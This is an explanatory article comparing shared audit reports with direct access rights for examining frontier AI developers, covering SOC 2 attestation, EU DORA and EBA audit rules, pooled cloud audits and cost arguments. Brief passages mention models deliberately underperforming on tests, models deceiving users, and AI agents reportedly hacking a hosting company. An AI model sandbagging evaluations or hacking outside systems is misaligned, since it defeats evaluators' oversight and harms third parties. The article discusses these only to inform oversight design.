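# Shared audit reports or direct access: how customers and regulators can examine frontier AI models

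## What a shared report is and what a right of access is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, called frontier developers, train them, and most customers use them through a paid online interface without holding a copy. A customer or regulator that wants to know whether such a model is safe to rely on can examine the developer and the model directly, which requires a right of access in a contract or a law. Or it can read a report by an outside examiner. The developer hires the examiner and shows the same report to everyone who asks for assurance. Companies that rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon and Google faced this choice earlier, and most now read the shared report.

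A bank might use a frontier model to read loan applications. Its software sends the documents to the developer's servers, which return a summary and a risk rating. The bank can see what it sent and received, but not which of the developer's staff can open the loan files, how the developer tested the model before selling it, or whether the model it uses in March is the same one it used in January. The bank's supervisor, the public authority that oversees banks, would like to know these things too, and also how many other banks use the same model, since one fault could affect them all at once.

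The bank cannot transfer its responsibility to the developer. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms manage their technology suppliers. The European Commission added detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), under which a contract with a supplier does not relieve the bank's management of its duties to regulators and clients. The accounting firm KPMG warns more generally that managers remain accountable for tasks they delegate.

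### Four ways to examine a supplier

The EU rules cover information technology services in general, and they distinguish between the possible arrangements more carefully than everyday language does. Applying them to the bank and the AI developer gives four possible arrangements.

| | Individual customer audit | Pooled audit | Shared report | Regulator's own examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who commissions it** | The bank | Several customers together | The developer | The regulator |
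| **Who sets the scope** | The bank, within its contract | The group of customers | The developer, with the examiner it hires | The regulator, within its legal powers |
| **Who examines** | The bank's own auditors, or a firm it appoints | The members' auditors, or a firm they appoint | An outside firm that the developer pays | The regulator's staff, or people it appoints |
| **Who reads the result** | The bank, and its supervisor on request | The members, and their supervisors on request | Customers and regulators to whom the developer gives it | The regulator, which can inform other supervisors |
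| **Who can demand more** | The bank | The group, or any member with a right of its own | Customers only if their contracts allow it | The regulator, with penalties behind it |

Pooled audits and shared reports both use one examination to serve many customers, so people often confuse them. Customers commission a pooled audit and decide what the auditors look at, whereas the provider commissions a shared report and agrees with its examiner on what to cover.

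AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has described a pooled audit that ran from February to December 2024. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a non-profit association of European financial institutions, ran the audit so that its members could exercise their own audit rights. Urbas (2021), writing for Google Cloud, counted 39 banks and insurers in the association. The group sent its members' auditors to AWS sites in Europe and North America, where they checked selected services against a published set of cloud security controls. AWS announced the audit under a headline in which AWS "successfully completes" it, so readers could mistake the audit for a certification that AWS had earned. The announcement lists the areas that the auditors covered but none of their findings.

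The distinction has legal consequences. Under the Commission's regulation, a bank may use certifications and provider-supplied reports, but it may not "over time rely solely" on them. That limit does not apply to pooled audits, because a bank that joins one is using its own right to examine, alongside others. *Guidelines on outsourcing* (Rummel, 2019), a set of slides on the European Banking Authority's earlier rules, draws the same distinction. A bank is therefore mistaken if it files a SOC 2 report (the accountants' report on a provider's controls that cloud customers usually receive) under "pooled audit", because the limit still applies to that report.

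A right of access is an entitlement that its holder might never use. Under DORA, when a supplier supports one of a bank's critical or important functions, the contract must grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the bank, anyone the bank appoints and the supervisor, together with a right to copy important documents on site. The parties may agree on another form of assurance if one customer's audit would affect the rights of others. The smallest financial firms may also delegate their rights to an independent third party that the supplier appoints, an arrangement close to a shared report. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, cloud providers commonly prefer reports and certifications to individual audit rights because many customers share the same facilities.

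DORA gives regulators a second route, which does not depend on any bank's contract. The EU's financial authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system (a critical third party), and one of them then becomes its Lead Overseer. The overseer writes its own yearly plan for examining the supplier. It can demand internal documents, including contracts and security audit reports, and inspect premises. If the supplier refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. These powers are much weaker outside the EU, which is a serious gap for a bank that buys its model from an American developer. To inspect a site outside the EU, the overseer needs the supplier's consent, and the local authority must not object.

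### How an attestation works

The value of a shared report depends on what accountants call attestation, in which an independent examiner checks a company's claim and signs an opinion on it. In a SOC 2 report, the company is a service provider and the examiner is a US accounting firm.

To get a SOC 2 report, the AI developer's managers first describe the system they run and claim in writing that the description is fair and that their controls are suitable. A control is any routine that keeps something from going wrong. For example, the developer might allow only twelve named engineers to open customers' files and have a manager review the list of names every quarter.

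The examiner then needs criteria for judging whether the controls are suitable. For SOC 2 reports, these come from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. They can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, and a given report may address only some of these. The examiner tests the controls against the criteria and writes an opinion. The finished report contains the managers' claim, their description of the system, the examiner's opinion, and the individual tests with their results, as the AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) shows. Because the report is detailed and meant for readers who know the service, the accountants' rules restrict its circulation. CPA Practice Advisor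 (2017) names customers, regulators, suppliers and directors as the usual recipients.

SOC 2 reports come in two types, and the bank should check the type first. In a Type 1 report, the examiner gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. For the developer's access list, the opinion would be that the rule existed on 30 June and would work if people followed it. In a Type 2 report, the examiner also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period. The examiner would ask for the records of each quarterly review that year and might find that nobody did the third-quarter review, which a Type 1 report could not have revealed.

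Examiners also work at different levels of assurance, or how sure they must be before they sign. US standards distinguish an examination from a review, and SOC 2 reports come from examinations. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains that an examination gives reasonable assurance, the same level as an audit of financial statements. A review gives limited assurance. The examiner mostly questions staff and looks for figures that do not fit, and needs considerably less evidence, though questions alone are not enough. Readers can tell the level from the wording of the conclusion. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a guide to the assurance of sustainability reports, describes a positive conclusion for reasonable assurance and a negative one for limited assurance. For the bank, a positive conclusion would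 be that the developer's controls worked. A negative conclusion would be that the examiner found nothing to suggest they did not, and the bank would learn much less from this if the examiner had not looked very hard.

Not every opinion is favourable. *AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, defines the variants for financial statements, and attestation uses the same terms. A qualified opinion is favourable "except for" some stated matter, such as the missed third-quarter review. An examiner gives an adverse opinion after concluding that the claim is wrong. An examiner who could not get enough evidence may disclaim, which means giving no opinion. The bank therefore has to read the report, and some customers evidently don't. Chaudhary (2019), in *SOC Reports for Cloud Security and Privacy*, warned against treating a report's existence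 as a checkbox, and described software companies that believed they were compliant just because they ran on Amazon's cloud and Amazon was compliant.

Even a clean opinion covers only what the company's managers have claimed. If a developer's managers claim nothing about how often the model misreads a loan application, the examiner has nothing to give an opinion on. One exception under US standards is a direct examination, which CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reported as a new type of engagement. The examiner does the measuring, and the company makes no written claim but must accept that the subject is its responsibility. An accounting firm could in principle examine a model this way, but it would still need criteria, and nobody has yet agreed on any for the behaviour of frontier models that compare with the AICPA's.

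### Auditing the company and testing the model

If the developer obtains a clean Type 2 report, the bank has good reason to think that the developer looks after the loan files, but it has learned almost nothing about whether the model reads them correctly. The closest category is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately for its purpose. That works for a payroll system, where the right answer follows from the rules, but nobody can specify in advance everything a language model should conclude from a loan application.

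Learning about the model itself requires a model evaluation, in which a tester sets the model tasks and scores what it does. The bank could run five hundred old applications through the interface and compare the model's ratings with how the loans turned out. Specialist evaluators test for more alarming things, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack or tends to deceive its users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true. For example, checking that a developer deletes loan files after thirty days, as it promised, is verification, while measuring how well the model reads those files is evaluation.

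An audit in their sense combines the two and covers the whole company, because either kind of evidence can mislead on its own. An evaluator may test a developer's well-guarded public product while the developer runs another version internally with fewer limits. Testing the right model in the wrong setting can also mislead, because a model can behave quite differently after the developer changes its standing instructions, filters or available tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make a sound finding misleading within days or weeks. A good test score also doesn't show whether a thief could copy the model and run it without filters.

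The cloud precedent therefore supplies only half of what the bank needs. Cloud reports concentrate on the provider's procedures. A December 2025 survey by Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators of frontier AI concentrated on what models can do and paid comparatively little attention to how the companies manage risk. A shared report on a frontier developer would have to cover both, and accountants have little experience assessing what models can do.

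How much an evaluator can learn depends partly on how much of the model the developer gives access to. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also covers the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and the computations inside the model as it produces an answer. Arrangements in between might let the evaluator read the model's intermediate reasoning or samples of internal logs. Brundage and colleagues tie these degrees of access to four levels of assurance.

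The bank gets black-box access to the AI model by paying for it, whereas a cloud customer cannot inspect a data centre by using it. The bank therefore needs no special right to run its five hundred applications. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no better access. Black-box access is not enough for every purpose, however. For instance, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, and an evaluator who sees only the answers will have trouble telling this from a lack of ability.

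White-box access to a model also doesn't replace access to the company, its records and its staff. The EU rules mostly concern access to the company. They entitle the bank to data and premises and let it test the supplier's systems, but they don't mention model weights, so a bank that asked for white-box access would have to rely on the rules' general wording.

### Three positions

The bank, its supervisor and thousands of others in their position need a way to learn whether a frontier model is safe to rely on. Proposals differ on who should hire the examiner, how many readers one examination can serve, and how much access the examiner needs.

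One position is that customers and regulators should rely on a shared report, because one expert examiner with deep access can find out more than thousands of separate buyers, and at a lower total cost. Another is that they need their own right to examine the models, because whoever commissions a report has a large say in what it covers. The third is that they should normally use shared reports and exercise their access rights only when a report is out of date, too narrow or hard to believe. The EU already requires roughly this arrangement of banks and their technology suppliers.

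## How cloud customers moved from their own audits to shared reports

Shared reports are older than cloud computing and began as a way to spare a supplier repeated visits from its customers' auditors. Suppose fifty health insurers pay the same company to process their claims. The company's figures end up in every insurer's accounts, so every insurer's auditor needs evidence that the figures are right. If each auditor visits the company to test its controls, fifty teams will ask its staff much the same questions. The company can instead hire an accountant to test the controls once, and give the report to all fifty insurers for their auditors. The Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010) explains the reports with a similar example.

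Banks had a further reason to want access to their suppliers, because they remain responsible to their supervisors for work they outsource. EU supervisors' guidelines from 2006 already included the right to audit among the terms of an outsourcing contract. This right was fairly easy to use when a supplier ran a tailor-made system for one bank, since an inspection disturbed nobody else. Cloud providers, however, sell a standard service to many customers from the same buildings. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for the EU's banks and their supervisors, explained how the right applied to them in its *Recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* (2017). By then, American accountants had been revising their own answer to the problem of shared suppliers for several years.

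### How SAS 70 reports became security certificates

From 1992, the US standard for shared reports was Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, or SAS 70. A SAS 70 report covered only the supplier's controls that could affect its customers' financial statements. It was intended for the customers' auditors, who would know which controls to look for. Demand for these reports grew after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required managers of US-listed companies to report on their financial controls, including the parts they had outsourced.

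Data centres and early cloud companies then learned that potential customers worried mostly about security, so they began showing them SAS 70 reports. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), a column from the professional association for IT auditors, describes how the reports became a marketing tool. Large companies posted them on their websites as a seal of approval, although the accountants' rules restricted the reports to customers and customers' auditors. A hospital that outsourced its pharmacy might ask for a SAS 70 report to satisfy itself about patient privacy, which the standard did not cover.

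There was also no standard list of controls. The supplier's managers decided which ones the auditor would test, and according to ISACA the auditor was not allowed to choose them. A hosting company could therefore leave out its backup procedures, pass every test on the controls it had listed, and give the report to a customer whose main concern was losing data. ISACA treats such gaps as honest oversights, but Jay Heiser, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, was more critical. In a statement reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security* (2010), he argued that a favourable report proved only that the supplier carried out the controls it had paid the auditor to evaluate. He also said that a supplier that called itself "SAS 70 certified" was either ignorant or deceptive, and the Journal of Accountancy confirmed that no such certification existed.

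Gartner accepted that a Type 2 report gave very high assurance about the controls it covered, but objected that readers assumed the supplier had listed every control that mattered to them. An auditor could reasonably spot what was missing from a report on payroll processing, but the buyer of a cloud service often had no comparable expertise. Gartner recommended that buyers combine the reports with other evidence, including on-site assessments by their own staff, and predicted that by 2012 no cloud customer would accept a SAS 70 report alone as proof of security. The standard was about to disappear, but some customers apparently kept accepting reports without further scrutiny, since Chaudhary warned in 2019 against treating a report's existence as a checkbox.

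### SOC reports and FedRAMP

The AICPA replaced SAS 70 for reports on periods ending on or after 15 June 2011 and divided the reports by purpose. SOC 1 reports serve the original purpose of informing customers' financial auditors. SOC 2 reports cover security and related matters, which cloud customers had been trying to learn about from SAS 70 reports. A supplier that wants a report it can publish can commission a SOC 3 report, a short version without the detailed tests. The Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) warns that many customers will find too little detail in it.

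SOC 2 fixed the most obvious fault of SAS 70, which was that each supplier wrote its own yardstick. Examiners now use the AICPA's criteria instead. But managers still make most of the choices that determine what a reader can learn. They decide which of the company's services the report covers, which subjects it addresses, whether it is Type 1 or Type 2, and how long a period it examines. The 2011 article notes that there was no generally accepted minimum period. It advises managers to consider their readers' needs when they set the scope, which is sensible advice, but a customer cannot enforce it. A cloud provider could commission a report on the security of its storage service, for example, while a customer relied on its database service and cared most about availability. (Some SOC 2 reports have failed in worse ways, when the examiner did not do the work properly.)

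The US government kept more control when it became a large cloud customer. Under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which began in 2011, a cloud provider has an accredited assessor test its service against security controls the government selects. An agency reviews the results and authorises the service, and other agencies can then reuse the same file without ordering another assessment. A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate for their purposes, though each still decides whether to accept the risk. The provider usually hires the assessor, as with a SOC 2 report, but it cannot drop an awkward control. The government, which relies on the results, decides most of what the assessor examines. Few private customers are large enough to obtain such terms.

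### Why cloud providers resisted individual audits

The providers' most practical objection was that too many customers might visit. An interviewee told Computer Weekly that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not accept customers turning up at their data centres all the time, and that this refusal conflicted with regulators' demands for unfettered access. The EBA heard similar complaints when it consulted on its cloud recommendations in 2017. It received 47 responses and summarised them without saying who made each argument, so some of the objections below may have come from banks that wanted cheaper compliance as well as from providers.

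Respondents argued that an audit for one customer could put other customers at risk. Customers of a public cloud share machines and networks, and only software keeps their data apart. An auditor might disrupt another customer's service or expose its data while probing the system for weaknesses, or might see that data on a screen by accident. Respondents also called full audit rights unworkable for a standardised service sold on standard contracts.

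Respondents also doubted the value of a visit. A cloud provider splits data into encrypted pieces and spreads them over many machines, sometimes in several countries. An auditor who visits one building can check the locks and the visitors' log but can't see what happens to a particular bank's files. Respondents thought an auditor would learn much more from access to the systems and data over a network.

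These are good arguments against some kinds of audit, but they do not justify relying on the provider's report. Interviewing engineers or reading access records poses far less risk to other customers than attacking a live system. If inspecting buildings reveals little, the auditor should spend more time on the systems, which still requires a right of access. Customers can also reduce the number of visits by sending one joint team, without letting the provider choose the team or its questions.

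The EBA agreed that the right of access should cover only the premises and systems that the provider uses for the bank's service, but it refused to exclude data centres. It also confirmed that the right covers access over a network. Some respondents had proposed that banks should audit directly only in exceptional cases, such as when a provider's report had shortcomings. The EBA rejected this, reasoning that a bank needs the right to audit to meet its responsibilities, even if it does not use it every time. It also rejected a proposal that cloud providers should organise pooled audits, because customers organise these themselves.

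Banks also complained about common contract terms that limited the number of audits in a year or charged the bank for the provider's cooperation. The EBA agreed that a contract should not limit the right to audit, but left charges to the parties, so a provider could grant an unlimited right and still make each audit expensive. Pinsent Masons' *Audit rights in outsourcing* describes these clauses as often heavily negotiated, as one would expect when the law requires a term that the supplier dislikes.

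### The European Banking Authority's conditions

The 2017 recommendations applied from 1 July 2018, and supervisors had to follow them or explain why they did not. Under the recommendations, every bank that used a cloud provider needed a written contract giving the bank, its appointed examiners and its statutory auditor full access to the relevant premises, devices, systems, networks and data, and an unrestricted right to inspect and audit. The bank could then choose, according to the risk, whether to send its own auditors, join a pooled audit, or rely on certifications and reports from the provider. If an audit technique might endanger another customer's systems, the bank and the provider were to agree on another way to get similar assurance.

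The bank could rely on the provider's reports only under certain conditions, which the EBA tightened in its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing. These replaced both the 2006 guidelines and the cloud recommendations on 30 September 2019, according to the law firm Ganado Advocates' *EBA/GL/2019/02*. The 2019 guidelines covered all outsourcing but required full audit rights only for critical or important functions, such as a bank's payment system. The European Commission's 2024 regulation under DORA then made nearly the same conditions legally binding.

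| What a bank must do before relying on a provider's certification or report | Condition since |
|---|---|
| Be satisfied with the provider's audit plan | 2019 |
| Ensure that the report covers the systems and controls that the bank itself regards as key | 2017 |
| Ensure compliance with the relevant regulatory requirements | 2019 |
| Study the report thoroughly, keep doing so, and check that it is not obsolete | 2017 |
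| Ensure that future versions still cover the key systems and controls | 2017 |
| Be satisfied that the examiner is competent | 2017 |
| Be satisfied that the examiner followed widely recognised standards and tested whether key controls worked in practice | 2017 |
| Have a contractual right to request changes to the report's scope, at a reasonable frequency | 2017 |
| Keep a contractual right to audit the provider individually | 2019 (a separate requirement in 2017) |
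| Avoid relying solely on such reports over time | 2019 |

A bank that receives a cloud provider's SOC 2 report therefore needs its own list of key systems before it can judge whether the provider's managers have included them. A Type 1 report does not meet the requirement to test whether controls worked. If the period covered by the report ended eight months ago and the provider has since moved the bank's data to a new system, the bank may have to treat the report as obsolete. Under the 2017 recommendations, banks were also to consider the examiner's qualifications and expertise, whether the provider changed examiners from time to time, and whether someone had rechecked the underlying evidence.

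Suppose the bank finds that the report omits its database service. The rules give it only the right to make a reasonable request that the provider add the service next year, and the provider might refuse because no other customer has asked. The bank can then use its right to audit, alone or with others, which is presumably why the EBA made that right a condition of relying on reports. Without it, a bank with a poor report could only complain or leave the provider, which can take years.

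No text gives a number of years after which reliance on reports becomes excessive. In the slides on the 2019 guidelines, Rummel interpreted the rule to mean that the bank must at some point perform its own audit or appoint its own external auditor. A bank that accepts reports for two years and then takes part in an audit seems to comply, but it is less clear that a bank complies if it has accepted reports for ten years without using its right to audit.

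Supervisors kept the same rights as the banks throughout. The 2017 recommendations required the contract to give the bank's supervisor, or anyone the supervisor appointed, full access and unrestricted audit rights of its own. The provider had to cooperate fully with a visit, and supervisors were to refuse any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from following EU law on exchanging information. A supervisor who found a fault at the cloud provider, however, was to impose any measures on the bank. The supervisor could make the bank renegotiate or move its data, but the recommendations gave it no way to order the provider to repair anything. (DORA's direct oversight of critical suppliers partly fills this gap.)

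### The contract rights under DORA

DORA, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since 17 January 2025. It made audit rights that had rested on guidelines mandatory contract terms. Under the section *Key principles for a sound management of ICT third-party risk*, no other contract or internal policy may impede the bank's unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must cooperate fully when the bank, its appointed examiner or the supervisor comes on site, and the contract must include a duty to provide details of the scope, procedures and frequency of inspections.

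The act also requires the bank to decide in advance, based on risk, how often it will audit and which areas it will cover. If the technology is highly complex, the bank must verify that its auditors have the skills to examine it, whether they are employees, an outside firm or a pool. The bank must also be able to end the contract if the arrangement means its supervisor can no longer supervise it effectively. The European Commission requires the bank to assess, before it signs, whether the supplier agrees to terms that make audits possible in practice, including on site.

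DORA gives cloud providers some relief by letting them agree with a customer on alternative assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights. For instance, if a provider shows that a bank's proposed test would expose other customers' records, the two could agree on a review of test results from an isolated copy of the system instead. Sending a SOC 2 report without the customer's agreement does not satisfy the clause. The clause is also fairly narrow, because inconvenience to the provider is not enough to trigger it. Its wording is looser in one respect than the EBA's 2017 version, which asked for a similar level of assurance, while DORA refers only to alternative levels.

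The Commission's regulation treats the bank's own audit, by its staff or a firm it appoints, as the normal method, and allows pooled audits, certifications and provider-supplied reports "where appropriate". When it adopted the regulation, the Commission said it had clarified the text to make this distinction. In 2017, the EBA had let banks with capable auditors choose not to use them, and had ranked no method above another. The rules thus became more favourable to individual audits while cloud customers increasingly used other methods.

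The regulation's reference to an agreed audit frequency could weaken the right. The bank must be able to perform individual and pooled audits "at its discretion", but must carry them out in line with that frequency. A provider might read this as permission to offer one audit every three years. DORA's ban on contract terms that impede the right weighs against this reading, as does the EBA's earlier view that contracts should not cap the number of audits. Until a supervisor or court settles the point, a bank would be wise to negotiate an exception for serious incidents.

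A questioner asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, about a technology company owned entirely by the financial firms that use it. The owners wanted to appoint one independent auditor through the company's general meeting and do without separate audits in normal circumstances. EIOPA's official answer, *DORA 252* (July 2025), accepts pooled audits and lets the firms coordinate their choice of auditor. But each firm's management remains responsible for approving the auditor and the audit's frequency, scope and method. Even though the firms own the company, each must also keep the right to request changes to the audit clauses and to conduct its own audit if it thinks this more appropriate.

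### The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group

European financial firms began pooling their cloud audits before the EBA had finished its recommendations. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group started in June 2017, when firms that wanted to move regulated work to American cloud providers needed full audit rights from them. Girg and Bahnemann (2018), in *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)*, described the early rounds on behalf of Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange. They listed agreeing and enforcing "unrestricted audit rights" among the main obstacles to using the cloud.

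They based their case for the group on a small calculation. If a full audit takes the provider 100 units of effort, and 80 of these go on questions that every customer would ask, two separate audits take 200. If the two customers ask the common questions together and the rest separately, the provider's effort falls to 120. Each customer also does less work, because it does its own 20 units and only a share of the common 80.

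The same assumptions give a total of 80 + 20*n* for *n* customers, compared with 100*n* for separate audits. For 39 customers, Urbas's 2021 figure for the group, the provider's effort would fall from 3,900 units to 860. The saving stays below 80 percent however large the group, because each customer's own questions still take 20 units. A shared report takes the provider roughly 100 units no matter how many people read it. Girg and Bahnemann chose these figures for illustration rather than measuring them, but the arithmetic suggests that pooling suits a few dozen banks much better than a provider's entire customer base, and that a shared report leaves out the 20 units that differ for each customer.

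After a trial audit of AWS in the second half of 2017, the members concluded that the format worked. In November they decided to go beyond a trial and audit Microsoft's Azure cloud, and on 18 December they invited other financial firms to take part. They held the first workshop on 1 February 2018 and planned to finish preparing by about April and to complete fieldwork and reporting by about July. In the trial, some firms ("passengers") had helped only with the concept and the broad scope, while others ("crew") did the work. The group admitted only crew to the Azure audit.

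A firm could join an audit only if it was a customer of the provider and its own contract gave it unrestricted audit rights. It had to supply at least one auditor and one legal contact, and pay its own costs. The group would not hire an accounting firm to audit on everyone's behalf, though a member could bring in outside auditors to work under its direction. These rules made membership costly for a small bank, but they also meant that the people who examined the provider worked for its customers.

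An audit ran roughly as follows:

1. The members signed an agreement on how to work together, and the provider waived the confidentiality terms that would have stopped its customers from exchanging information about it.
2. The members compared the most serious risks, set priorities and wrote a detailed audit plan, then sent the provider a formal letter with the scope, the dates and a first request for documents.
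3. The auditors worked partly from their own offices and partly on site, where they inspected data centres and operations centres.
4. They wrote up their observations and checked the facts with the provider before sending it the final report.
5. Each firm judged for itself what the observations meant for its own business, and followed up with the provider alone or through the group.

All members saw the plans, evidence and reports, so each could form its own opinion. For example, if the auditors found that a provider took three days to remove a departed employee's access, a bank that encrypted its data with its own keys might accept this in step 5, while another bank might demand a change. A SOC 2 report also lists individual test results, but its readers see only a summary of the evidence behind them.

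The group examined what the cloud industry calls security *of* the cloud, which includes the provider's buildings, hardware, platform and staff. Each member had to check its own security *in* the cloud, meaning how it had set up its passwords, permissions and logs. This division let members pool their audits because the provider's side is largely the same for every customer.

AWS describes the group's audit as annual, and it had already begun the 2025 round when it announced that the 2024 round was complete. The 2024 round covered topics ranging from the handling of security incidents and privileged access to customers' ability to move their data elsewhere. In its 2021 policy on outsourcing, the Prudential Regulation Authority accepted pooled audits, as well as certificates and individual audits, for British banks, which DORA does not cover.

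Outsiders learn very little about what the auditors find. Under the group's rules, members could discuss their methods with interested firms but could not share results about a particular provider. Most of the public accounts come from the audited companies, which have an obvious interest in presenting an audit as a success. AWS's announcement quotes the group's coordinators, but they praise AWS's "exceptional collaboration" and mention no weakness. The Deutsche Börse slides come from the customers' side and describe the method in much more detail, but they were written before the Azure audit was complete. Public sources therefore don't show whether the pooled audits have uncovered problems that the providers' SOC 2 reports missed. That comparison would be the best available evidence on whether pooled audits are worth the extra effort.

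### A right that customers seldom use alone

No public register records how many banks still audit cloud providers on their own, but the number appears to be small. Providers objected to these audits from the start, the EBA offered cheaper alternatives, and some of Europe's largest financial firms, which could best afford separate audits, chose to pool them. Most other customers were never likely to get an audit of their own. A retailer that rents the same servers as a bank usually gets the SOC 2 report and whatever else its contract promises.

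The banks nevertheless kept their individual right of audit, probably because of their supervisors rather than their own bargaining power. Respondents to the 2017 consultation stressed that financial firms had little power in negotiations with large cloud providers. But supervisors made the right a condition of using the cloud for regulated work, so a provider that refused it would have lost those customers. The pooled audits also depended on this right, since only firms that held it could join the group.

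## The case for relying on one shared report

Supporters of shared reports on frontier AI mostly want something more ambitious than a SOC 2 report. An outside examiner would spend months inside the developer, testing the models as well as the procedures, and then publish conclusions that everyone else can use. Fathom, a US nonprofit, proposes that the government set safety outcomes and license expert bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check whether AI systems meet them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the main attraction is keeping the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate and giving users a signal they can trust. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts.

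Fathom helps to fund AVERI, the think tank that Brundage cofounded to promote auditing, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons argue that financial firms can oversee a supplier's AI without seeing its algorithms. Between them, supporters make five arguments, about cost, the shortage of examiners, security, comparison between developers, and small customers.

### The cost of examining the same developer many times

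Suppose each of *C* customers examines each of *D* developers, and each examination costs *c*. The total cost is *C* × *D* × *c*. If each developer instead commissions one examination and shares the report, the total falls to *D* × *c*, however many customers there are.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a light examination lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough one would cost $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialised checks could cost several million dollars a year. If a thousand customers each used the same five developers and commissioned their own examination of each at $1 million, the total would be $5 billion. Sharing one examination per developer would cost $5 million.

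That comparison leaves out the readers' work. Each customer has to study the report and check that it is current, at a cost *r*, and then deal with whatever the report leaves out, at a cost *g*. For example, the bank that reads loan applications with a frontier model would still want to run its five hundred old applications through the model. Assume that *r* is $20,000. In Girg and Bahnemann's illustrative split for cloud audits, a fifth of the work went on questions specific to one customer, which suggests $200,000 for *g*.

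| Arrangement | Formula | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer examines every developer | *C* × *D* × *c* | $5 billion |
| Shared reports, ignoring the readers' costs | *D* × *c* | $5 million |
| Shared reports that every customer checks | *D* × *c* + *C* × *D* × *r* | $105 million |
| Shared reports that every customer checks and supplements | *D* × *c* + *C* × *D* × (*r* + *g*) | $1.105 billion |

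Sharing still saves almost 80 percent, but the examinations now make up less than half a percent of the total, and the readers pay the rest. Keeping the report narrow would therefore be a false economy. If each developer spent another $1 million on a wider examination that cut each reader's gap by only a tenth, the developers would spend $5 million more and their customers would spend $100 million less.

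Sharing saves money as long as *r* + *g* is less than *c* × (1 − 1/*C*). That limit is $999,000 per customer and developer with a thousand customers, and $500,000 with two. With many customers, sharing therefore stops saving money when checking and supplementing the report costs a typical customer about as much as a fresh examination, perhaps because the report covers a different product. A single customer can reach that point much earlier than the group. A bank that would have to spend $1.5 million to fill its own gap would do better with its own examination, even if the other 999 customers are happy with the report.

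Most of the saving is hypothetical, because most customers would never commission a million-dollar examination and the $5 billion would not have been spent. A shared report gives these customers information they would otherwise have done without, but the value of that is much harder to put a figure on.

Another objection is that repetition can be useful. FINOS, which runs open-source projects for financial firms, published a complaint that banks keep rebuilding the same evidence about their cloud controls "without any meaningful increase in safety". The complaint, in FINOS's *Common Cloud Controls* (2026), is convincing for paperwork that describes identical controls. It is less convincing for tests of an AI model, because a second examiner will try things that the first did not. If each examiner has an even chance of finding a certain fault, and the chances are independent, one examiner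 finds it half the time, three find it 87.5 percent of the time and ten almost always do. (Examiners who use the same methods will do worse than this, because they will miss the same faults.)

Supporters of shared reports can accept this point and still favour sharing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred people, asks developers to host several evaluation organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. In the example, three examiners per developer would cost $15 million, which is still trivial next to the readers' costs. The cost argument therefore supports a few shared reports on each developer at least as well as it supports one.

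### Too few people can do the work

Too few qualified people exist to carry out thousands of separate examinations, even if there were money to pay for them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues point out that many people with that expertise own shares in the developers. Politics further limits the choice of auditors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI safety.

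The same few evaluators appear repeatedly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access like that of Anthropic's employees. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and another specialist, Apollo Research (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). METR had also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and one contractor did the work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

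If an examination takes five experts three months, it would take 6,250 person-years of expert work for each of the thousand customers in the example to examine all five developers separately. Five shared examinations, one per developer, would take about six person-years in total.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that every examination needs the same experts. To test how well a model reads loan applications, the bank mainly needs people who understand loans. More demand would also draw more people into the field, whereas a few shared contracts might keep it small. Brundage and colleagues themselves want a large and varied pool of auditors, since a small group of regulars could become a single point of failure, and they suggest training academics to enlarge it. But training takes years, and Brundage warns elsewhere that too much demand too soon could lead auditors to produce "low-grade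 audits" to meet deadlines and make a profit. The shortage of experts is a good reason to share examiners in 2026, but it should become a weaker one if the training works.

### Each further insider adds a security risk

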